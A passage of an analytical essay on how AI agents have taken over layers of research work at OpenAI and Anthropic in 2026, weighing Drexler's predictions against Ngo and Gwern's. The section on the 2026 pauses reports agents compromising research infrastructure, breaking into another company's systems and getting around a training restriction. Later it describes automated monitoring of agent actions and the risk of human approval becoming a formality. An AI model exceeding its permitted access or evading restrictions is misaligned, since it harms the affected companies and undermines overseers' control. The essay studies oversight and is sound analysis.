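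The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that its research staff worked.

The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If interventions came at a steady rate, people would intervene at least once in more than five out of six successful two-day tasks. Needing this help is consistent with the definition of an intern, because an intern works under direction.

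OpenAI's measure isn't independent either. The company wrote the definition, chose when to announce that it had been met, and used its own AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded. It also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents need the most help on problems with no clear answer, the true rate of intervention could be higher.

OpenAI's records give some idea of which layers of integration have passed to agents. The company classified its coding agents' text output by type of work. Technical help and experiment monitoring had grown noticeably since January, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. Attendance fell at several teams' sessions for helping researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. So the agents seem to have taken over much of the technical layer and some diagnosis of software faults. OpenAI says that people still set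 the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes this arrangement as people deciding what needs doing while several agents work on "bounded pieces". That is close to Drexler's idea of AI services, even though general agents do the work. A company can apparently use general agents and still divide the work into limited tasks.

### Agents waiting for people

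The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, and that the company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a later study of Anthropic's workforce, in which agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for people to give them instructions, feedback or approval. Work on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes an engineer who described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

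Agents can spend most of their time waiting without reducing output, so the 80% figure is not a reliable measure of the integration share. Suppose each agent works for ten minutes and then needs ten minutes of its user's attention. A user who deals with five agents in turn gets back to each one every 50 minutes, so each agent works for ten minutes and waits for 40, or 80% of the time. If the user closes three of the sessions, the other two wait only 50% of the time, but the user still finishes six rounds of work an hour.

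A brain emulation programme would therefore need to log when its work as a whole is held up. A microscope that sits idle when it could be imaging the next sample usually costs more than an idle copy of a language model.

The example also shows why a company would want agents to need less attention. If each agent worked for 50 minutes between questions and still needed ten minutes of attention, one person could supervise six, and each would spend about 83% of its time working. Anthropic could get much of the benefit by building agents that need fewer instructions, without letting them choose the company's research goals.

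### An outside assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It had access to internal data and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to the use of AI but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

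The staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regarded these guesses as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the company as a whole could have gained much less. If 55% of the original work became 12 times faster and the other 45% stayed the same, the work overall would be about twice as fast, by Amdahl's law.

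Most of the acceleration came from researchers using AI as an assistant. METR found signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this. It also warned that the benchmarks behind its estimate use tasks that are easy to check. Agents have also done best on such tasks in experiments, so the same tools might speed up the diagnosis of a failed brain model by much less.

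Outside researchers made these judgements, but readers can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other AI developers. Much of the removed evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

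METR also disagreed with a judgement Anthropic made about itself in its August report on the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

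A brain emulation programme that rated its own use of agents could make similar mistakes. An outside reviewer with access to its records might notice sooner than the programme's managers that people had stopped making certain decisions.

### The pauses of 2026

Some of the clearest cases of people resisting the pressure for speed came after agents exceeded their permitted scope. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. Agents had also broken into another company's systems, and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

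On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, one of its newest models, might have dangerous hacking abilities, and it restricted Astra to more secure research systems. In the following week, the computing power allocated to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by a further 59%. But OpenAI's researchers found other uses for most of it, and the allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the combined allocation, which fell by only about 2%.

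Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got around another restriction during training, OpenAI announced a broader pause. It covered other training of its most capable models, as well as evaluations and most uses in which those models operate tools.

Some of the companies' leaders also wanted to go more slowly. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that President Trump rejected new rules.

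Anthropic has kept developing new models since then. The Indian Express reports that it completed one training run in August and September and another in September and October, both for unreleased models. METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers the year since October 2025, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic slowed down in the weeks after Amodei's appeal. McCandlish said in November that the company would soon publish its own analysis and take new safety and security measures.

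The pauses show that people can still stop agents when they think the danger is serious enough. But much of the response the companies described was stronger controls and more monitoring, which let the agents go back to work. OpenAI resumed some tasks under such controls and kept others paused. Neither company announced that it would permanently return research work to people.

A brain emulation programme would have less control over pauses like these, because it would probably rent its agents from an AI company. If the company withdrew a model for safety reasons, the programme might lose the system it relied on to diagnose faults while work on animals and tissue was still pending. It could reduce this risk by having agents write usable notes and by keeping some scientists in practice at diagnosis. Both would take time, even when the agents were working well.

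### How the two predictions have fared

Drexler expected people to leave the research loop but continue to make strategic choices and oversee the work. Ngo and Gwern expected the human role in decisions to become more and more of a formality. The table shows who performs each layer of integration in these cases.

| Case | Technical layer | Diagnostic layer | Directive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain projects described earlier | People and narrow tools | People | People |
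| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | The two companies connected GPT-5 to the laboratory; machines do the physical work | GPT-5, using measured results | GPT-5 chooses experiments within a goal that people set |
| Anthropic's enzyme search | Agents search the data; people do the laboratory experiments | Agents found the pattern; nobody yet knows its function | People chose the subject; agents chose the candidates |
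| AI research at Anthropic | Largely Claude, with human direction or supervision | People and Claude | Mainly people |
| AI research at OpenAI | Largely agents, with frequent human help | Agents help with software faults; people judge the research results | People set the priorities |

People have stayed in the loop longer than Drexler and Gwern predicted, at least in AI research. At Anthropic, agents wait for instructions most of the time, and at OpenAI, people intervene in most of the longer tasks that succeed. The Ginkgo project comes closer to what Drexler and Gwern expected, but it pursued one measurable goal with cheap, repeatable experiments.

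Drexler's prediction has been more accurate about strategic choices. People set the goals in every case in the table, and at OpenAI they also decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. The small amount of planning text from OpenAI's agents is weaker support than it may appear, because a decision to abandon a project with thousands of lines of code can fit into one sentence. Agents could influence many such decisions without writing much about them.

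Human approval also hasn't become a formality everywhere. Anthropic's reviewers delay the work, which suggests they aren't approving everything unread, but the delays also give Anthropic a reason to want less review. The software company described earlier responded to the same pressure by letting more code through without comment or human review.

The evidence on monitoring gives Ngo and Gwern more support. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screened every action before the agents carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people received about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. This may be a sensible use of their time if the software picks the right 50, but to check whether it does,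 they would also need to examine a random sample of the rest.

Drexler expected AI to help people with oversight, so automated screening doesn't contradict him, but screening makes it harder to tell whether people are guiding the work or approving it as a formality. If people intervened less often, that could mean either that agents were making fewer mistakes or that people had stopped looking for them. Planting faults to see whether people catch them would help to show which.

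Changes in hiring may also weaken human oversight. NDTV reports that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires, though total technical hiring increased. Managers now put more weight on judgement than on specific technical skills. But people usually acquire judgement by doing simpler work first, and if agents do most of that work, fewer people may learn enough to challenge them later.

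Ngo and Gwern's prediction also depends on AI becoming better than people at these decisions. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So people may still be choosing the research direction because they are better at it, rather than because they are determined to keep the job. The two predictions will be easier to tell apart if agents start to choose research directions better than the scientists do. Drexler would then expect leaders to ask the agents for options and sometimes refuse the one they recommend. Ngo and Gwern would expect refusals to become rare, even when leaders had good reasons for them.
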